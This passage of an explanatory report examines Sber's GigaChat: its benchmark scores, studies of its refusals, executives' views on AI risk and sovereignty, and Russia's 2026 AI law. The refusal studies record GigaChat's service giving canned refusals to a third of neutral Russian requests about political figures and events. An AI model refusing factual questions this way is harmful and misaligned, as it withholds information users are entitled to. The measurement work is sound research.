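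In 2026 Sber reported a MERA score of 0.713 for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, up from 0.663 for GigaChat 2 Max in the same comparison but still well below the human score. (The table in *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* misspells the benchmark as "MEPA".)

Skoltech, a university outside Sber, gave GigaChat a different exam in March 2026. Its professors wrote 500 new multiple-choice questions on computer science, and GigaChat answered 76.9% correctly. Eight senior scientists then tested it on three exam papers, each with a theoretical question and a practical task, and asked it to explain its answers. They gave it 7 out of 10, a grade of 4 ("good"), according to Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026).

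Sber published its own comparison of GigaChat 4 with five Chinese and French models and no American ones. ITWeb reported that GigaChat 4 came first in Russian dialogue with 86 points, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 82, and tied for first with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on general tasks. The scores don't measure how far GigaChat 4 is behind the best models in the world.

### A "censorship filter"

None of these tests covers what GigaChat declines to discuss. The ethical statement in *GigaChat Family* rules out using the research to censor, spread disinformation or infringe the right to access information. It also says that, to prevent misuse, the models' API (the interface through which other programs send them requests) "includes a censorship filter" against inappropriate content.

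The two statements may be less contradictory than they sound. Most AI companies filter out some harmful content, and the team may have used "censorship" loosely to mean this. But a filter that also blocked factual questions about politics would conflict with the team's own rule on access to information. The paper doesn't list the blocked topics, although under the Code, information about AI systems should be as open as possible.

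### The Ghent University study

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) at Ghent University in Belgium measured how often 14 models refused to discuss 2,371 political figures, including politicians, diplomats, activists and soldiers. Each prompt was "Tell me about" followed by the person's name. The study covered the six official languages of the United Nations, but each model answered only in those it supported, which for GigaChat were English and Russian. Of the models' 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals.

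The researchers divided refusals into three kinds. Error refusals are error messages from the service. Canned refusals are prewritten messages that replace the model's own answer. The researchers identified these by finding the same text in many answers. They counted all other refusals as generated, meaning written by the model itself. To detect generated refusals, they had another language model compare each answer with the person's Wikipedia page and decide whether it matched the page, described someone else or was a refusal.

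GigaChat refused 33.5% of the prompts in Russian and 7.5% of those in English. Its Russian rate was the highest that Noels and colleagues found for any model in any language. YandexGPT was second in Russian at 27.0%, and no non-Russian model refused more than 3.4%. Nearly all of GigaChat's refusals were canned responses, which made up 33.2% of its answers in Russian and 7.5% in English.

The rate also depended on where the person was born:

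| Birthplace of the political figure | GigaChat's refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Russia | 38.1% |
| Africa | 28.8% |
| Latin America | 24.1% |
| Asia, excluding China | 21.3% |
| Other developed countries | 17.4% |
| United States | 16.0% |
| China | 15.8% |

GigaChat therefore refused most often when asked about Russian figures, but it also refused to describe more than a quarter of the African figures, few of whom can matter much in Russian domestic politics. The filter seems to cover political figures in general, and Russian ones more strictly. Noels and colleagues write that Russian models tend to refuse more about Chinese figures, but in their own data GigaChat refused least often about them.

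The researchers also looked for "soft censorship", which they defined as leaving out something that at least 80% of the models mentioned. In English, GigaChat left out a widely reported accusation of a crime for 8.5% of the 47 Russian-born figures concerned, compared with 23.4% for GPT-4o. The sample is small and the comparison excludes refusals, but it gives no sign that the answers GigaChat did give were unusually sanitised.

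Noels and colleagues caution that it is often impossible to tell whether such behaviour is intentional, and they use "censorship" whether or not it is deliberate. They also did not fully separate refusals caused by filters from those caused by ignorance or technical limits. Ignorance is unlikely to explain most of GigaChat's refusals, since the model described many of the same people in English. The gap between the languages could result from a deliberate policy for Russian users or from a crude list of blocked words that Sber compiled mainly in Russian.

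### Meduza's test

The independent Russian news site Meduza tested GigaChat in late January 2025, extending an experiment by another outlet, Holod. Meduza asked its questions in Russian and called the project "by no means scientific". The title of its article, *‘Certain topics are temporarily restricted’*, comes from GigaChat's standard reply that language models have no opinions and may make mistakes.

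Meduza received canned refusals when it asked:

- what happened on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine
- who should make concessions in the war
- how the opposition politician Alexey Navalny died
- what kind of political regime Russia has
- what the Chinese leader Xi Jinping has in common with Winnie the Pooh

When asked who Taiwan belongs to, GigaChat described both sides' positions. It refused to describe the events in Tiananmen Square in 1989, but when Meduza asked about the photograph known as "Tank Man", it explained that the Chinese military had used violence against demonstrators and killed many civilians. It then refused to give the number of dead.

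The Tiananmen exchange suggests that the model had the information and that a filter reacted to the wording of the questions. The reply to a second question about Navalny mentioned repeated sensitive topics and told the user to try again in an hour. The software around the model probably applies this kind of rule.

### Filter or model?

Anyone can test this by running the open weights without Sber's service. In one informal check, a user tested the preview version of GigaChat 3 Ultra with 21 politically sensitive questions about Russia, such as who started the war in Ukraine. The model refused to answer two of them in English and three in Russian. Another language model judged the answers and found a pro-Russian bias in three of those in Russian and none of those in English. GPT-4o also gave three biased answers in Russian. Alibaba's Qwen3 favoured the Communist Party's position in 19 of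 21 answers to questions sensitive in China.

GigaChat's online service refused a third of neutral requests in Russian, while the open model answered most questions chosen for being sensitive. This suggests that the service's filter is the main source of the refusals. The fixed wording of the refusals and the Tank Man answer are consistent with this explanation. If it is right, a company that runs the open weights on its own computers, as Sber encourages Russian firms to do, gets a model that refuses less often than the public chatbot.

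The evidence is not conclusive, however. The Ghent researchers tested an earlier model, GigaChat Max Preview, and asked about people rather than events. The open-weights check used only 21 questions, and even a model that refused a third of such questions on average would refuse three or fewer in a set that small about one time in twenty.

The preview also lacked the full DPO stage that the later version received, according to *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*. Preference training is one stage where a model can learn to refuse. Sber may have trained later versions to be more cautious, and the values test in the 2026 AI law may give it another reason to do so.

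GigaChat 4 allows a better test because Sber offers it both as open weights and through its chatbot. Researchers could ask both versions the same Russian questions and compare the refusals.

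## What Gref and Sber say about risk, regulation and sovereignty

### Gref on the risks of AI

On 5 March 2024 German Gref gave a lecture on AI to young people at the World Youth Festival in Sirius, near Sochi. The World Youth Festival's report, *We grossly underestimated artificial intelligence* (2024), takes its title from his main point, which was about AI's abilities, not its dangers. He said people had expected creativity to remain human, and generative AI had proved them wrong in 2023. He also predicted that AI would next split large tasks into simpler ones and organise the work itself, which is a fair description of the agents Sber now builds.

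A participant from Kazan asked whether it was time to set up a laboratory to protect data from AI itself. Gref replied that Sber had a cybersecurity laboratory, a "Red Team" of "legalized hackers" who try to break its products, and another team that develops defences. Red teams at AI companies may also check whether a model deceives its users or helps criminals, but Gref described only ordinary security testing for vulnerabilities. He named no document that lists the threats Sber tests for.

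At a SberUniversity conference on 23 October 2026, Gref said that he had been alarmed about AI some two years earlier. He had not known which functions it would master, where its limit was or what would be left for people, because the tool they had invented was beginning to act as a subject in its own right, ПРАЙМ reported. Gref said that he had since got over this but had new worries, and he called the pace of AI probably one of the biggest challenges of the day. At the same event he described AI as still a "baby" that covers only the intellectual side of a person and none of the emotions, according to РИА Новости.

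Gref has also described a more reassuring division of labour, in which people make the decisions and AI helps them. In May 2024 he told China Daily that AI should make people aware that they are taking a decision, show them all their options and explain the long-term consequences (Yuan, 2024, *Sber cuts out its own path in world of artificial intelligence*). In June 2026, the technology site Ferra.ru reported him as saying that people would increasingly set goals, make decisions and answer for results while agents did part of the thinking. In Sber's retail lending, however, AI already makes almost all the decisions.

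At Sber's GigaConf technology conference on 23 September 2026, Gref said he now considered AI agents reliable at carrying out tasks, though their accuracy had been 55% at best a year earlier. But he called it "a big question" whether companies should trust them with complex tasks. ПРАЙМ summarised this as a warning that such trust was premature. Gref said that large models already beat the best experts in finance, but still needed work before banks could rely on them as they do on conventional systems built up over decades.

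Gref was cautious about agents but not about adopting AI in general. At the same conference he said that companies could no longer wait for AI to become cheaper and more reliable, because they might lose ground to competitors, according to a Sber press release that PrimaMedia published. The two positions are compatible if a company starts with tasks where it can measure mistakes, such as lending. In February 2026 Gref said that losses were 60% lower than with manual work, according to Interfax's *All banking processes could be transferred to AI going forward* (2026). An agent that plans its own work for several hours is much harder to check.

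At the St. Petersburg International Economic Forum in June 2026, Sber also presented a "self-evolving" agent that could get better at its work without constant manual adjustment, according to www1.ru's *AI taught to self-evolve* (2026). The Code's clause on recursive self-improvement covers "strong" AI, and this agent may fall well short of that. An agent can improve by rewriting its own instructions while the underlying model stays the same.

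Sber's executives have been more dramatic about the danger of another country getting too far ahead. In Reuters' *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners* (2025), Gref's first deputy, Alexander Vedyakhin, compared the influence AI would give leading countries to that of nuclear weapons. At Sber's business breakfast on 5 June 2026, Gref spoke of a "huge risk" that someone would use AI to gain a decisive lead in military technology, and likened the period to the Manhattan Project. The quotation site CEOInterviews published his words in *Herman Gref on AI military applications*. Fear of falling behind gives a country a reason to build AI faster, unlike fear of losing control of it, which is usually an argument for slowing down.

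In these remarks, Gref and his colleagues take no position on the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They also give no forecast for human-level AI and no plan for dealing with a system that escapes control. They may have addressed these subjects elsewhere. Gref's comment about a tool becoming a subject comes closest to a worry about loss of control, and he presented it as a past state of mind.

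### The Bank of Russia and overregulation

The Code and the guidance that Sber's managers helped write from 2021 to 2025 are voluntary. This is only indirect evidence of what those managers wanted from lawmakers, since a company can prefer voluntary rules on ethics and still want a law that gives it data or customers. Direct requests to lawmakers from Gref, Vedyakhin or Andrey Neznamov, who chairs the Code's commission, would be better evidence. The commission's view that companies should not always have to disclose their use of AI suggests a preference for light rules, as does Gref's statement at GigaConf that each company should assess the risks and then decide for itself how far to trust AI.

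The Bank of Russia has been more explicit. In May 2026 its governor, Elvira Nabiullina, told a congress of Russian banks that the main AI risk was "overregulation". She supported a law that defined general concepts and encouraged Russian models, but thought few people understood the risks well enough to write detailed restrictions. With such restrictions, she said, "everything will just come to a standstill". Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026) also quotes two bank chiefs who agreed with her. Andrei Kostin of the state bank VTB wanted "maximally liberal legislation", and Vladimir Verkhoshinsky of Alfa Bank said that regulating AI at this stage was unnecessary and, professionally speaking, impossible.

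Nabiullina's argument is stronger against detailed technical rules than against basic rights for customers. The Bank of Russia, which she heads, had already recommended in 2025 that an employee review an AI decision when a customer asks. Regulators could make that recommendation binding without predicting what the next generation of models can do.

### Was GigaChat built from scratch?

In July 2026, a Chinese outlet asked Vedyakhin about possible limits on access to China's best AI. He claimed that the Alliance's members had built their language models "from the very beginning" as a sovereign stack, independent of external suppliers. According to AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions* (2026), he attributed this to Russian infrastructure, computing power and engineers. He expected access to Chinese models to become more regulated but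 not to end.

This is clearly an exaggeration when it comes to hardware. Two months earlier, Gref had said he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips. According to Bryanski (2026), in *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model*, Russia depends heavily on imported electronics, and China is its main supplier in sensitive sectors.

The software is harder to judge. GigaChat's developers say they trained the model themselves and credit DeepSeek's published design for some of their choices. Dubow (2025), in *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language*, an opinion column in The Moscow Times, makes the stronger claim that "DeepSeek's code forms the basis for MAX." Using a published design is different from using code, and a third possibility is that Sber started with DeepSeek's trained weights.

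| What Sber might have borrowed | What that would mean | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Sber built its own model to a published plan | Matching descriptions and configuration files, or an acknowledgement by the developers |
| Code | Sber used or adapted DeepSeek's software | Matching source files, licence notices or unusual programming errors |
| Weights | Sber continued training a model that DeepSeek had already trained | Layers of the same size whose numbers resemble each other far more than chance would allow |

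The developers' own acknowledgement settles the question of design, but Dubow's column doesn't compare code or weights to support the claim about code. It links to a technical post by Sber and a DeepSeek paper, and notes that MAX and DeepSeek both scored 80% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, but two unrelated models can easily get the same score.

Dubow may also have confused two GigaChat models. He says MAX has 20 billion parameters and a context window of 131,000 tokens, but those figures match Sber's smaller open model. Even if he is right about the code, Sber could have trained its model from scratch, because the same software can train different models.

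Researchers could test for borrowed weights by comparing the open GigaChat with DeepSeek's open models. GigaChat has its own tokenizer, which makes a direct copy less likely, but developers can fit a new tokenizer to an existing model. Outsiders cannot access the proprietary versions, so to have those checked, Sber would have to show an inspector its training logs and saved copies of the model from the earliest stages, when its weights were still close to random.

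None of these tests would detect another kind of dependence, through training data. Sber's newer models rely heavily on synthetic data. If foreign models generated much of it, GigaChat learned from them without containing any of their code or weights.

Kostin joked in May 2026 that "whatever we do, we still have Chinese letters appear". He did not name a model, and stray Chinese characters can come from training on Chinese text as well as from building on a Chinese model's weights.

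### How far behind China

Sber's estimates of the gap have been fairly steady:

| Date | Speaker | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Russian industry leaders | About 6 months behind global competitors |
| June 2026 | Gref | 6–8 months behind China |
| September 2026 | Gref | About 6 months behind China, which is about as far behind the US |
| October 2026 | Anton Frolov, head of generative AI at Sber | About 6 months behind China and 12 behind the best US models |

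The first estimate comes from bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025), which relayed a Kommersant report. The June figure of six to eight months has a weaker source, CEOInterviews' *Herman Gref on AI development gap*, which quotes a video of Sber's breakfast. TASS confirms the event and Gref's claim there that Russia was "definitely" among the top five AI countries, but its summary omits the figure. Kommersant reported his September estimate of about half a year.

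In June, Gref expected the gap to narrow, according to TASS. But at GigaConf in September he said, "I'm afraid this lag will persist", the radio station Говорит Москва reported.

He blames the shortage of computing power. He says the developer who can run the most experiments in parallel wins. More chips let a developer try more designs, settings and training methods at once and find the good ones sooner. He considers Russian developers equal to Chinese developers in other respects, according to the technology magazine Компьютерра.

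Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of the presidential administration, disagreed in part at the same event. He said that larger models were running into limits and that how people used a model mattered much more. Frolov told the state news service Вести that coming second is an advantage because Sber can optimise its development and spend far less. But copying known solutions does not help a company overtake the one that finds them.

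Yandex's director of AI development, Alexander Krainov, shares Gref's view of the chips. At a security conference in late September 2026, he warned that unequal access to computing power would make Russia fall behind. BFM.ru reported that participants expected the gap to widen.

At AI Journey on 26 November 2026, Gref said that AI progress had sped up two to three times that year (РИА Новости's *Греф отметил прогресс в развитии ИИ в 2026 году* (2026)). If so, being six months behind now means a much larger gap in ability than it did in September 2025.

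Critics outside Sber attribute Russia's lag in AI to deeper causes than a lack of chips. In a 2026 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, the economist Aleksei Kiselev argues that the war, sanctions and the emigration of specialists have widened Russia's technological gap with other countries. He notes that the most successful Russian high-tech businesses now operate abroad, such as Nebius, the Dutch-based company of Yandex's founder, which sells AI computing power to Microsoft. He blames 15 years of stalled institutions rather than a shortage of talent, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026).

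The rankings also measure different things. Gref's top five lists countries that can develop their own foundation models, while Vedyakhin counted seven countries with home-grown AI in 2025. The consultancy Tortoise Media put Russia 31st in a broader ranking that Dubow cited in January 2025. Russia could be one of the few countries that build large models even if its AI industry is weak overall.

### The AI law of July 2026

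The State Duma passed Russia's first dedicated AI law on 8 July 2026, a day after its first reading. The upper house approved it on 17 July, according to Вести. Putin signed it, and the official portal published it on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

The Digital Development Ministry had published a much stricter bill in March. It would have allowed only Russian citizens to create sovereign and national models, and required developers to train them only on data of Russian origin. Rosneft, MegaFon, Wildberries and other companies objected that the rules would raise the cost of introducing AI by 20–40% and double the time to launch products, because all Russian systems used foreign components and open datasets. The government then dropped the restrictions and cut the bill from 21 articles to 13, according to the security news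 site SecurityLab. The original data rule would have been a problem for Sber too, since most of the web data used to train its open GigaChat model was in English.

The final law applies to large foundation models, which it defines as programs with at least one billion parameters that perform many intellectual tasks at a human level. The parameter threshold is low, and even Sber's open model of 2024 exceeds it twentyfold. РАПСИ, a Russian legal news agency, gives the fullest account of the two new categories:

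- A sovereign model is one that a Russian legal entity develops at every stage. The whole development cycle, including training, must be fully reproducible.
- A national model also has a Russian developer, but may use foreign components, including other large models with an open licence.

Developers in both categories must use Russian-owned data centres inside Russia to answer users' requests and store data. Their models must also pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the aim was to give Russian AI "its own color", Interfax reported.

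Inspectors might apply the values test by putting sample questions to a model, examining its training data or looking at the service around it. The method matters for GigaChat because its refusals seem to come mostly from a filter in the online service. Testing the chatbot could lead Sber to make that filter stricter. Testing the underlying model could lead Sber to train it to be more cautious about politics, which would affect everyone who runs the weights.

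The law lets the government decide where organisations may use only sovereign or national models. State information systems are a likely candidate. For banks and the rest of the financial market, the government needs the Bank of Russia's agreement. Systems that already use large models are exempt until 1 September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia.

In return, the law gives developers access to state data for training and lets them use copyrighted works without permission if the works are public and free of technical barriers to analysis. The Duma rejected amendments that would have simplified the national status for small businesses and created state data centres for training. The rejection probably favours companies such as Sber that can pay for their own data centres.

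The general provisions were due to take effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on the two categories, developers' duties, labelling and copyright take effect on 1 March 2027, so in December 2026 no model can yet hold either status. The law creates no new offences or penalties, and existing legislation governs liability.

### Why Sber is "sovereign" and Yandex "national"

Unnamed sources cited by SecurityLab in June 2026 said that, under the draft, Sber's model met the criteria for a sovereign model and Yandex's met those for a national one. This was not an official decision. The sources' reasoning seems to follow from the definitions. Sber says it trains GigaChat itself, which fits the sovereign category's requirement to develop a model at every stage. The national category is for developers who build on foreign models or other foreign components.

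This sits awkwardly with Vedyakhin's claim that the Alliance's members had all built independent models from the beginning, since Yandex is a founding member.

Sber's place in the first category is also uncertain. The government newspaper Российская газета wrote that sovereign models may contain only domestic components. A design idea from a DeepSeek paper is probably not a "component", but a piece of DeepSeek's code could be, and borrowed weights almost certainly would be. The reproducibility requirement may also be hard to meet. Outsiders cannot replicate GigaChat's training, although Sber could give a state inspector data that it withholds from the public.

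The status could be valuable to Sber, which might face little competition for some uses if the government reserves them for sovereign models. The label may also help it abroad. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported that in June 2026 Vedyakhin was promoting "sovereign" AI to governments in the Global South that distrust Western models' privacy practices and content controls.

### Voluntary rules alongside the law

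The law does not replace the Code. An earlier version of the bill covered the entire AI market, but the final one focuses on large foundation models, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). In *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law firm Denuo describes the law as a framework that mainly offers developers incentives. This is close to Nabiullina's request in May for general concepts and encouragement for Russian models.

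Where the law now has a rule, it takes precedence over the Code. On labelling, for example, the law requires sites and programs with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia to let people mark content as AI-generated, but users decide whether to do so. The Duma rejected a Communist proposal to make labels compulsory. An organisation can still promise more openness under the Code than the law requires.

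The law changes little for an applicant who is refused a loan. Its main requirements concern a model's origin, location and values, and РАПСИ's account of them includes no right to an explanation or to a review by an employee. A bank could therefore use a fully compliant sovereign model to refuse a loan, and the applicant would still depend on the Bank of Russia's voluntary code for a review.
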